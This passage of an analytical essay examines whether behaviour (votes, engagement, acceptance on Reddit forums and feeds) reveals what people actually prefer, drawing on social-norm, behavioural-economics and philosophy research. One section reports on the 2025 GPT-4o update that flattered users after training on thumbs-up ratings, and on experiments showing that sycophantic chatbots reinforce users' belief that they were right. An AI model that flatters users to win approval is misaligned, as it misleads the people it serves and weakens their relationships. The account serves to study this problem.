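In a larger study, *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) measured both people's private opinions and what they did after learning what others really thought. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, who attended in groups of about 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in their session would agree, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

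The researchers then showed a random half of the men how the others in their session had really answered. Each man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

| Outcome | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home, 3–5 months later | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
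| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The last difference could be due to chance, and the husbands supplied all the later figures. Sign-ups rose from 21% to 34% among men who hadn't overestimated support and barely changed among men who had. One would expect this pattern if the information worked by correcting beliefs, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

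The men might have claimed to support women's work because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men across the country and asked half of them how many statements on a list they agreed with, but not which ones. By comparing lists with and without the statement on women's work, the researchers could estimate support without learning any one man's view. The estimate was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

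In that national sample, only 4% of the men had a wife working outside the home. An observer who inferred opinions from behaviour would have wrongly concluded that nearly all of them opposed it. Misjudging their neighbours' opinions can't explain the whole difference between 82% and 4%. A man can think that women should be allowed to work and still prefer that his wife stay at home, or his wife may not want a job. Even among the men who learned their neighbours' actual opinions, about two-thirds took the gift card. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University, largely replicated the underestimation of support but found "markedly different patterns" on questions about the effect on families.

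### Hiding what one wants

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. This can happen without pluralistic ignorance. People under a dictatorship may cheer at a parade while knowing that their neighbours are pretending too. Pluralistic ignorance can also arise without anybody expressing a false opinion. In Miller's example, every student in a lecture is lost, nobody raises a hand for fear of asking something stupid, and each concludes from the silence that the others understand.

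People who hide a minority preference can keep hiding it after most others come to share it. In *Social Conformity Under Evolving Private Preferences*, Duffy and Lafky (2021) ran an experiment in which private preferences changed until most people held what had been the minority view. Members of the new majority still tended to follow the old norm.

Members sometimes follow norms they don't prefer, which is a reason to trust upvotes more than replies. Other members of a Reddit forum can't see who upvoted what, so somebody who secretly likes stock cubes risks nothing by upvoting a comment that recommends them. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants publicly agreed with a group's obviously wrong answers, but the false agreement disappeared when the experimenters promised anonymity. Replies and reposts carry a username, and acceptance density is built from replies, so it includes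 views that members only pretended to hold. Votes can still be affected, because members who like stock cubes can't upvote a recommendation that nobody dares to post.

### How members come to enforce a norm they dislike

Unpopular norms last longer when people punish those who break them as well as complying themselves. Without punishment, the first person to break such a norm might bring it down, like the child who laughs at the naked emperor in Andersen's story. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) asked why anybody would enforce a norm she wishes would go away. They answered that people who comply insincerely worry about being found out, and criticising others is an easy way to look sincere.

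They built this idea into a computer model with 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few true believers always follow the norm, and they put pressure on others when too many neighbours break it. Everybody else dislikes the norm, with a strength S spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. The pressure on an agent is the share of her neighbours who enforce the norm minus the share who enforce the opposite. Disbelievers follow two rules:

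- If the pressure is greater than S, she complies.
- If it is greater than S + 0.125, she also enforces. The 0.125 is the cost of enforcing and equals one neighbour in eight.

Suppose a disbeliever has three believers next to her, all enforcing the norm, and nobody is enforcing the opposite. The pressure is 3/8, or 0.375, which is enough to make 99% of disbelievers comply and about two-thirds of them enforce, since enforcing requires S below 0.25. Once she enforces, the agents beyond her may also have three enforcers next to them, and the norm spreads.

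Five believers placed together could set off near-universal compliance among 995 agents who disliked the norm. The believers could then stop enforcing it, because the disbelievers enforced it on one another. Five believers scattered at random had no such effect. Five believers also failed when every agent could observe every other, because five enforcers among 1,000 agents created a pressure of about 0.005, far below the 0.125 that even the least committed disbeliever needed before enforcing the norm.

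A small forum where everybody reads everything resembles the population in which the cascade failed, while a large forum where members see only part of the discussion is closer to the grid. But the model shows only what would happen if people followed these rules, so in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested whether they do.

In the first experiment, 52 students each tasted three samples of non-alcoholic wine. Samples A and B came from the same bottle, and C was the same wine with vinegar in it. Each student saw on a screen that four fictitious tasters had rated A highly and B even lower than C. The student then rated the samples, and afterward a fifth fictitious taster gave A and B the same rating. Of the 51 students whose data were not lost in a computer crash, 27 rated B below A.

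The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. Those who had gone along with the majority gave the dissenter worse grades than the majority if everybody would see the grades, but better grades if nobody would. (Another 11 students rated B above A, although nobody had encouraged them to, so some of the 27 probably just thought that they tasted a difference. They would have had no reason to grade the dissenter differently in private, so they don't explain the switch.)

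The second experiment used a deliberately meaningless essay by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard professor. Students who rated it privately gave it an average grade between C and D, while those who rated it publicly, after four fictitious students had praised it, gave it nearly a B. Again, the more students had conformed, the more they favoured fellow conformists over a dissenter, and this effect was stronger in public.

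In the third study, 45 students guessed how somebody who had publicly praised the essay would rate it privately. They guessed 7.73 if he had marked down a critic and 6.31 if he hadn't, so enforcement makes people look more sincere, at least to strangers. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that this argument implies groups will enforce norms as long as they have insecure members with something to prove.

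The effect has limits. In a pilot study, the students didn't go along when the fictitious tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it. Willer and colleagues suggest that people need some doubt about their own judgment before they will enforce someone else's. The students also gave up nothing by enforcing the norm. Still, scolding replies on a forum are weaker evidence of a norm's popularity than they seem, because some may come from people who use stock cubes themselves.

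### What members say when somebody asks

Researchers can compare what forum members post with what they report in a survey. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed 108 active members of political forums on Reddit who had passed a quiz on which posts came from their own forum. When participants believed they held a minority view, 72.6% kept it to themselves, and they were half as likely to post it as people who thought they were in the majority. So if a forum is evenly split but one side wrongly believes it's outnumbered, the discussion will look about two to one against that side.

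Offline groups can make the same mistake. Miller describes a 1972 study at Vassar College, where students overestimated how liberal their fellow students were, apparently because the most liberal students and teachers were the most vocal.

Surveys also suggest that moderation can survive without users' approval. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (2023), Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues surveyed 798 users of a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Most supported the rules but often disagreed with how moderators applied them. The estimated correlation between users' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule. It was only slightly higher when users tried to predict what moderators would do. Most users didn't know how moderation worked, so they weren't knowingly putting up with decisions they disliked.

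This matters more where moderators remove a lot. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* reports removal rates from 16.0% in r/conspiracy to 41.5% in r/changemyview, which is also one of the forums in Gerard and Volkova's test. The surviving posts in r/changemyview therefore partly reflect the moderators' judgment.

Moderators may also want a different kind of community than other members do. In *What Makes Online Communities "Better"?*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) surveyed 2,769 Reddit users from 2,151 communities. Moderators wanted their communities to be 56.7% less democratic than other members did, and members of the same community disagreed about how safe it was.

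Any of this would be hard to discover from votes. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) infers what 80 Reddit forums value from their most upvoted comments. All 80 rewarded humour and brevity in the 2016 data, and all but r/legaladvice rewarded humour in the 2022 data. These results are compatible with Weld and colleagues' survey because the two studies measured different things. A member can upvote a comment for being funny, but "more democratic" describes a whole forum, so even sincere votes on comments leave out what members want from the forum as a whole.

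### Members who leave

Members who dislike a norm can also leave the forum instead of staying and keeping quiet. Acceptance among the remaining members then becomes more unanimous, although nobody has changed their mind.

In a hypothetical forum of 100 members, 40 like the rule against stock cubes and 60 would rather drop it. Each month, 10% of the remaining objectors and 2% of the remaining supporters leave. After a year, about 17 objectors and 31 supporters remain, so support for the rule has risen from 40% to 65%. New members will probably strengthen the trend, since people who use stock cubes have little reason to join.

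The majority who remain sincerely prefer the rule, so its acceptance now correctly reflects what current members prefer. It does not show that the rule won people over, or that the people who first joined the forum wanted it. The difference could be serious in a support forum. If members of an eating disorder community tend to leave when they recover or when the advice starts to harm them, the replies that remain popular suit those who stayed.

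*Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) provides some evidence on how members might begin to follow norms they don't prefer. The researchers matched members of four political forums who had also taken part in r/changemyview with members who hadn't. Those who engaged with opposing views wrote with less hostility but got lower scores from their own side. Social sanctions in r/changemyview were not enough to drive them out of it in the short term, but they may matter over a longer period.

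The comparison may also miss the members who were treated worst. The researchers counted a forum as someone's home only if that person's overall score there was above 1, which excludes anyone the forum had firmly rejected.

A researcher could follow the same accounts over time to find out how much departures matter. If the regulars vote as they always did while the forum's totals become more lopsided, the membership has changed rather than its opinions. Interviews with people who left would help show whether they objected to the norm or just lost interest in cooking.

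### A preference for doing what others do

A defender of the correspondence can reply that following a norm expresses a preference too. Someone who gives measurements in cups because everybody else on the forum does may like grams better, but she prefers being understood to using them. On this view, her behaviour does show what she wants.

The reply is correct but incomplete. Suppose every member gets 3 points from matching the others and 1 point from using grams. If everybody uses cups, each member gets 3. Anyone who switches to grams alone gets 1, so nobody switches. If they all switched together, each would get 4. The use of cups is stable and sincere, yet every member would prefer a forum that uses grams. Members reveal a preference for cups *given that the others use cups*, which isn't the same as a preference for a forum that uses cups.

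Different kinds of evidence can help to tell why people follow a norm.

| Why members follow it | What they privately want everybody to do | When they learn what others privately want | When a few members break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They like it | Keep it | Little changes | Little changes |
| They want to match one another | Keep it or switch | They wait until they expect others to switch | Little changes unless enough people switch together |
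| They overestimate others' approval of it | Drop it | Many drop it | It may collapse quickly |
| They fear the people who enforce it | Drop it | It depends on whether the enforcers stop | Enforcers punish them, and the norm may survive |

A private survey should ask what members would post in the forum as it is and what they would want everybody to post. The first question alone wouldn't show whether members prefer the norm or merely follow it. The second won't separate people who misjudge others' opinions from people who fear real punishment, so it helps to correct their beliefs and see what they do. In Riyadh, learning other men's opinions led some men to change their decisions before their neighbours had changed their behaviour. That suggests fear of disapproval had held those men back, although some may also have expected their neighbours to act differently once the real opinions became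 known.

It is hard to infer members' preferences from how quickly a norm collapses. Kuran explained that a regime that seemed popular can fall within weeks because each person who speaks out makes it easier for the next. Suppose ten members of a cooking forum with a norm against stock cubes would all like to recommend them. One will do it whatever the others do, and the rest will join in only after 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others have, respectively. The first member posts her recipe and nobody follows. But if one of the members who needed two others becomes slightly bolder and needs only one, all ten end up recommending cubes. The members' private tastes are the same in both cases, so the survival of a norm isn't good evidence that people like it.

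A sudden change does not prove that people had secretly wanted it, either. Swedish drivers moved from the left side of the road to the right overnight in September 1967, although about 83% of voters had opposed the switch in a referendum twelve years earlier. They changed sides because the government had set a date and they expected everyone else to change too.

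## When behaviour departs from considered preference

Votes and viewing time can be misleading evidence of what people want, because people sometimes act differently from how they would have chosen to beforehand. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties the bowl of potato chips in front of her. The host concludes that she loves chips and refills it, although she was hoping he would move it out of reach. If he had asked her beforehand how many chips she wanted, she would have given a lower number. Nobody pressured her, and she didn't misjudge what the other guests wanted. The paper uses this example to explain why people spend long hours on social media and then regret it.

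### Five warning signs

Beshears and colleagues list five circumstances in which people's choices are likely to differ from their actual interests. Most of their examples come from retirement saving, but each has a counterpart in voting or viewing.

- Passive choice. Four companies began to enrol new employees in a savings plan unless they opted out. Six months after hiring, 86% to 96% were in the plan, compared with 25% to 43% when employees had to sign up themselves. A viewer who lets the next video start is making the same kind of choice, and so is a forum that leaves a post up because nobody bothers to report it.
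- Complexity. For every ten extra funds on a savings plan's menu, participation fell by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. A reader may likewise give up on a careful five-paragraph answer and upvote the one-line answer below it.
- Limited personal experience. New credit card holders pay five times as much in fees as experienced ones, who have learned from paying them. Forum voters rarely get such lessons, because most of them never try the advice they upvote.
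- Third-party marketing. Some funds that track the same share index charge about ten times as much as others, partly because of better branding. A manufacturer can similarly win upvotes for a poor kitchen gadget with a charming video.
- Choices over time. People often plan to do something worthwhile later and then don't do it when the time comes.

Beshears and colleagues illustrate the last problem with a numerical example that also works for a forum. Suppose a long guide to knife skills takes a member 4 units of effort to read and brings her 6 units of benefit soon afterwards. She gives anything that isn't immediate half its weight. On Monday, she counts the effort of reading it on Friday as 2 and the benefit as 3, so she bookmarks the guide. On Friday, the effort is immediate and counts as 4, while the benefit still counts as 3, so she watches funny videos of kitchen accidents instead.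 Her bookmarks and her viewing history therefore reveal opposite preferences.

Beshears and colleagues write that many people's choices taken together can reveal what they want if they all want the same thing and their errors cancel out. But errors don't cancel out when most people make the same one. If nearly everyone finds videos of kitchen accidents easier to watch than a cooking guide is to read, counting more views won't show which they prefer, just as counting more votes won't correct a cooking myth that most voters believe.

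### Two selves in one user

Kleinberg and colleagues built a model of a user who has an impulsive self and a reflective self, which they call system 1 and system 2. She goes through a stream of posts one at a time. With probability p, a post appeals to her impulsive self and she moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each post until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each post. The model also subtracts W for each post, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

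A session therefore has two parts. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, she gains v − W per post. In the second, she has had enough, but her impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) posts on average. These bring her no benefit and cost her W each. The expected length of the session, T, and her expected net benefit, S, are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

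If S would be negative, she stays away and both are zero.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants to read five posts on average. The table shows what happens as the platform chooses more tempting posts.

| Chance that a post tempts her on (p) | Posts read after she has had enough | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
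| 0.9 | – | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Judged only by session length, the platform would seem to be improving until p reached about 0.83, when the user would be reading ten posts per session and gaining nothing overall. If p rose any further, she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

A long session can be a good sign. If p were 0 and q were 8/9, she would also read nine posts on average, but she would want to read all nine and gain 9 instead of 1. Temptation can also come with a benefit. If the more tempting posts were also better, so that v was 2 + p, her benefit would rise from 5 to about 6.5 as p went from 0 to 0.55, and then fall. The platform can't distinguish these cases by session length alone.

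Return visits are more informative in this model, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. But a user would return for a net benefit of 1 as well as for one of 5, so she may still be getting much less than she could.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model is not evidence that real users are worse off, because it contains no data and assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual preferences. It also describes viewing, whereas a vote could come from either self. A member can upvote a joke on impulse, or upvote a recipe a week later because it worked.

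### The cost of retraining a feed

A user who notices the problem could try to correct her feed by ignoring posts that tempt her. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) uses another two-self model to work out when this is worth the effort. The reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximise engagement, and it starts by showing tempting items because enough other users want them.

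Suppose a tempting item is worth 8 to the user and a rewarding one is worth 10. If she accepts whatever she gets, she receives 8 every time. If she refuses the first item, she gets nothing for that round, but the algorithm learns what she is like and offers her rewarding items from then on. Let γ be the weight she gives to each round relative to the one before. Refusing is better if

$$\frac{10\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{8}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma > 0.8$$

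Shirali defines a user's effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), so the user must look more than five rounds ahead to decline the tempting item. If that item were worth 9, she would need to look more than ten rounds ahead, because she would gain less from each later round. A user with a shorter horizon accepts everything, so her record looks the same as that of someone who really prefers the tempting items.

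A button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it took some effort. Suppose pressing it reduces her utility by 1 and tempting items hold her attention twice as long as rewarding ones. She can press the button and still accept the tempting item half the time, so she gets 3 in the first round (half of 8, minus 1) instead of 0. The horizon she needs falls from 5 rounds to 3.5.

In practice, retraining a feed is probably harder. Shirali assumes that users know how much each kind of item is worth to them and that the algorithm interprets their refusals correctly. A real user may scroll past a post because she is tired, and a real recommender may need many refusals before it changes what it shows her.

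### What Twitter's ranking amplified

To find out whether a real feed shows people what they want, researchers have to ask them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant. The ranking relied on predictions of engagement, such as whether somebody would reply to a tweet or linger on it. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw the two sets shuffled together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

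The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents, or by them | +0.24 |
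| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking selected, which weakly supports the idea that engagement is evidence of preference. For political tweets, the result was the reverse. Twitter's experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to whether users wanted the political tweets they saw.

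In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by whether she had said she wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This ranking was bound to do well on satisfaction, because they built it from the participants' own answers. The tweets it selected were also less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement ranking.

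The ranking based on stated preferences was less partisan than the engagement ranking almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. Readers' feelings about either side didn't differ significantly between the two rankings. So participants objected more to hostility towards people like themselves than to hostility in general. If someone calmly says she wants to read insults about her opponents, impulse can't fully explain the insults in her feed.

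There may have been few polite tweets from opponents available, since each participant rated only about twenty tweets and half of those came from the engagement ranking. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Milli and colleagues also tried a version of the ranking based on participants' answers that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. But avoiding hostility was the researchers' aim, and they applied it only where participants had expressed no preference.

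### Young adults and the news

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) found more appetite for political variety among 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. In a survey, participants first had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and engage with whichever they liked. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but hadn't engaged with those sources any more than with low-quality ones.

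In interviews, the participants then built a news feed from 15 posts for one of three imaginary people: a liberal activist, a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. They put more trustworthy sources near the top than a ranking by total engagement did. On average, their feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Their feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, so Kim and colleagues suggest that stated preferences might not lead to echo chambers.

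But Kim and colleagues asked participants to choose for imaginary people, partly so that the participants wouldn't feel judged on their own habits. That may have made them more candid, but they were answering a question about what someone else should see. A person can believe that an undecided teenager should read both sides without wanting to read both sides herself after work. Milli and colleagues asked people about their own feeds, so their result is better evidence of what users want to see.

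The study also can't show how common the gap between behaviour and stated preference is. Kim and colleagues excluded four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to learn how people explain it. The design may also have widened the gap. The first task had a visible timer and instructions to engage instinctively, whereas the coin task required participants to weigh the posts against one another.

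### When users approve of flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which resemble votes on a forum. The ratings were useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company thinks that adding the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic.

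Before releasing an update to GPT‑4o, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went with the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

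Each thumbs-up may have been sincere. A user who asks a chatbot whether to quit her job might be pleased when it calls her brave, but not want a chatbot that calls everybody brave. The company can't tell from her rating of one answer what she thinks of how the chatbot answers everyone.

The GPT-4o case is only suggestive, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The company was also describing its own mistake. Experiments on flattery provide firmer evidence.

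Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models flatter people. They used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

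Then they ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which the forum had blamed the person asking, along with an AI response that either supported that person or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. The table shows the effect of flattery on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
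|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, participants rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This makes return visits questionable evidence of benefit, since people may come back because a model has convinced them they were right. The version of the paper published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported similar conclusions from three experiments with 2,405 participants.

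This is good evidence that flattery earns higher ratings and makes people less willing to make amends, but weaker evidence that it harmed the participants. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they did it or regretted it.

The forum's verdicts are also votes, but they come from strangers with no reason to protect the poster's self-image. Their votes may be better evidence than the poster's own rating of an answer when she asks whether she behaved badly. If she asks how to fix her software, her own rating is probably better, because she knows whether the answer worked.

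### Problems with asking people

If clicks and ratings mislead, a platform could ask people what they would want on reflection, but they may answer in ways that make them look good. A member asked about her ideal cooking forum may say she wants detailed discussions of technique because that is what a serious cook would say. Beshears and colleagues accept that people often use such answers to signal something about themselves, but point out that people also do this through their behaviour. For example, someone may publicly repost a long article for the same reason they would give a flattering survey answer.

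People also predict their own behaviour badly. At one company that Beshears and colleagues discuss, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Similarly, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year but failed to quit.

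These figures don't show whether the statements or the actions were mistaken. The smokers' failed attempts suggest they meant what they said, since stopping for a day is unpleasant. The employees only had to change a setting, so they may have been procrastinating, or they may have cared less about saving than they claimed. A useful test for forum members who say they want fewer jokes would be to offer a filter that hides jokes and see who turns it on and leaves it on.

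Beshears and colleagues therefore treat statements as one kind of evidence among several. They also recommend giving more weight to experienced people, to people with relevant training, and to choices people must make actively. When companies required employees to say yes or no to a savings plan, the enrolment rate was between the rates under opt-in and automatic enrolment, and closer to the latter. A cooking forum could ask members a month later whether they had tried the enzyme and would recommend it. Fewer people would reply than originally voted, but they would know how it turned out.

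A more basic difficulty is that reflection has no natural end. Suppose a Food52 member reads the question about vegetables left out overnight and immediately thinks she would eat them. After a minute, she remembers that some bacteria leave toxins that survive cooking, and she decides to throw them out. An hour later, she wonders how often people get ill this way, thinks about how much food her household wastes, and changes her mind again. Any of these judgements could be her considered preference, depending on when she stops reflecting.

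One could stop when further reflection no longer changes her mind. But a view can be stable because she is stubborn, and somebody who heard the same facts in a different order might settle on a different view. Beshears and colleagues also warn that some "education" is little more than marketing or brainwashing, so changing people's minds with more information doesn't always bring them closer to their interests. These problems are manageable for a narrow question. If she wants to avoid food poisoning and doesn't know about the toxins, telling her clearly helps. It is much less clear what we could learn from her reflection about how many jokes she should see.

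### Whether there is an inner rational agent

The economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux raise a more radical objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that economists who try to recover people's true preferences by removing the effects of psychological mistakes are treating a human being as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Psychology gives us no reason to believe in such an agent, they say, and so no reason to expect consistent preferences underneath the mistakes.

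Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. Even with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, he might still feel more desire for whatever he sees first. Reasoning well doesn't require him to feel the same desire in both cases, so even a perfect reasoner may have no consistent preference between cake and fruit.

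Suppose a forum member likes whichever comes first, the sieve reply or the enzyme reply, better than the other. Correcting for exposure would show how many readers saw each reply, but not which one she really prefers. If Sugden and his colleagues are right, she may have no real preference between them. The net benefit in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would then have the same problem, since it depends on a reflective self with settled views about the value of each post.

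Daniel Hausman, who used Romeo to argue that choices depend on beliefs, replied that economists can correct for mistakes without assuming an inner rational agent. This seems right for mistakes about facts. We can say that Romeo, or a member who upvotes unsafe advice, would have chosen differently with the right information, without supposing that either has a complete ranking of everything. But the reply doesn't help with the cafeteria customer, who isn't mistaken about anything.

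The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel take another approach, keeping only the preferences that don't depend on how the options are presented. If a member never picks the tweezers when the enzyme is available, wherever the replies appear on the page, we can say the enzyme is better by her standards. If her choice between the enzyme and the sieve depends on which comes first, we leave the two unranked. This avoids inventing a preference she may not have, but it can leave many pairs unranked, and a method such as DGRO needs a ranking for every pair it trains on.

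Another reply is that people often describe their own behaviour as a mistake. The guest who wanted the host to move the chips can see her behaviour that way without relying on an economist's theory about her inner self. Sugden can accept that some people see themselves this way and still deny that everyone with inconsistent preferences does. Someone who planned to have fruit and then enjoyed the cake may just have changed his mind.

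Sugden would rather give people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want than try to work out what they would want if they were fully rational. For a platform, that would mean offering several feeds and letting users switch between them. Twitter already let users choose a chronological timeline at the time of the audit. But a user who never changes the setting may prefer the engagement ranking, or she may be like the employees who stayed out of a savings plan because joining meant filling in a form.

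## When a community's preference ought to be followed

Suppose a forum has corrected its votes for the effects of position, copying, fear and impulse, and now knows which replies its members really prefer. It still has to decide whether to give people more of those replies. Members' preferences more or less settle how to write a measurement, but they can't settle whether food is safe to eat. Many questions fall between these, and philosophers have proposed several tests that a preference should pass before anyone acts on it.

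### Desired and desirable

In "Of What Sort of Proof the Principle of Utility Is Susceptible", the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued by analogy that happiness is desirable as an end. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Likewise, he wrote, "the sole evidence" that something is desirable is that people actually desire it.

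G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that "desirable" doesn't work like "visible". An object is visible if people can see it, so seeing it proves that it is visible. But something is desirable if people ought to desire it, and people desire many things they ought not to. Moore called Mill's step from what is desired to what is desirable "simply fallacious" because it confuses what can be desired with what ought to be. If "desirable" only means "can be desired", the argument works but doesn't show what is good.

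"Acceptable" has the same double meaning, which makes the following argument tempting.

1. The community accepts replies like r.
2. So replies like r are acceptable.
3. So a model ought to give people replies like r.

Line 2 follows from line 1 if "acceptable" means "able to win acceptance". Line 3 follows from line 2 only if "acceptable" means "good enough that people ought to accept it". On Food52, "I would eat them!" was acceptable only in the first sense. Gerard and Volkova avoid confusing the two senses by calling acceptance a descriptive signal, so anyone who deploys their model has to justify line 3 separately.

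Mill can be read more charitably, since he wrote "evidence", and evidence is weaker than a definition. A traveller who seems to see a lake has some reason to think there is one, even though mirages exist, and she should think again when she learns that she is looking across a desert at noon. Similarly, wanting something could be a reason to think it good until other facts count against it. On this reading, Mill doesn't need "desirable" and "visible" to have parallel meanings.

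His argument assumes that desires respond to what is good, roughly as eyes respond to what is there. That is plausible for a thirsty person's wish for water, but less so for a wish to keep scrolling through a feed whose designers chose each post to be tempting. The tests philosophers have proposed can be seen as checking whether a desire arose in conditions where it would respond to the right things.

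### What people would want if they knew more

Henry Sidgwick, in his *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), considered defining a desirable thing as one that a person would desire with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. He saw that this wasn't enough. The vegetables left out overnight might taste as good as Karman imagined and still make her whole family ill by morning. A better test has to include the consequences as well as the experience.

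In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a procedure in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Suppose a community member wants to eat vegetables containing a toxin that reheating doesn't destroy. She would picture the toxin each time she felt like eating them. If her desire faded, Brandt would call it irrational.

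The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that thinking vividly about facts can change a desire without correcting it. Someone who kept picturing her friends' digestion might stop wanting to eat with them, but that wouldn't make eating with them a mistake.

Peter Railton's version of the test, from his 1986 article "Moral Realism", offers a way to answer Gibbard. A traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, which is clear fluids. Because a person's informed self is only an adviser, it can lose its own appetite from thinking about digestion and still want the ordinary self to enjoy the dinner.

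This works well when members share an aim but lack a fact, as the Food52 voters probably did. On a matter of taste, informed advisers could all give different answers.

Full information can also leave a harmful wish unchanged. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites David Hume's view that good reasoning and full information are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself or others. A member who likes to see newcomers humiliated may know exactly how they feel and enjoy that.

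### Preferences about other people

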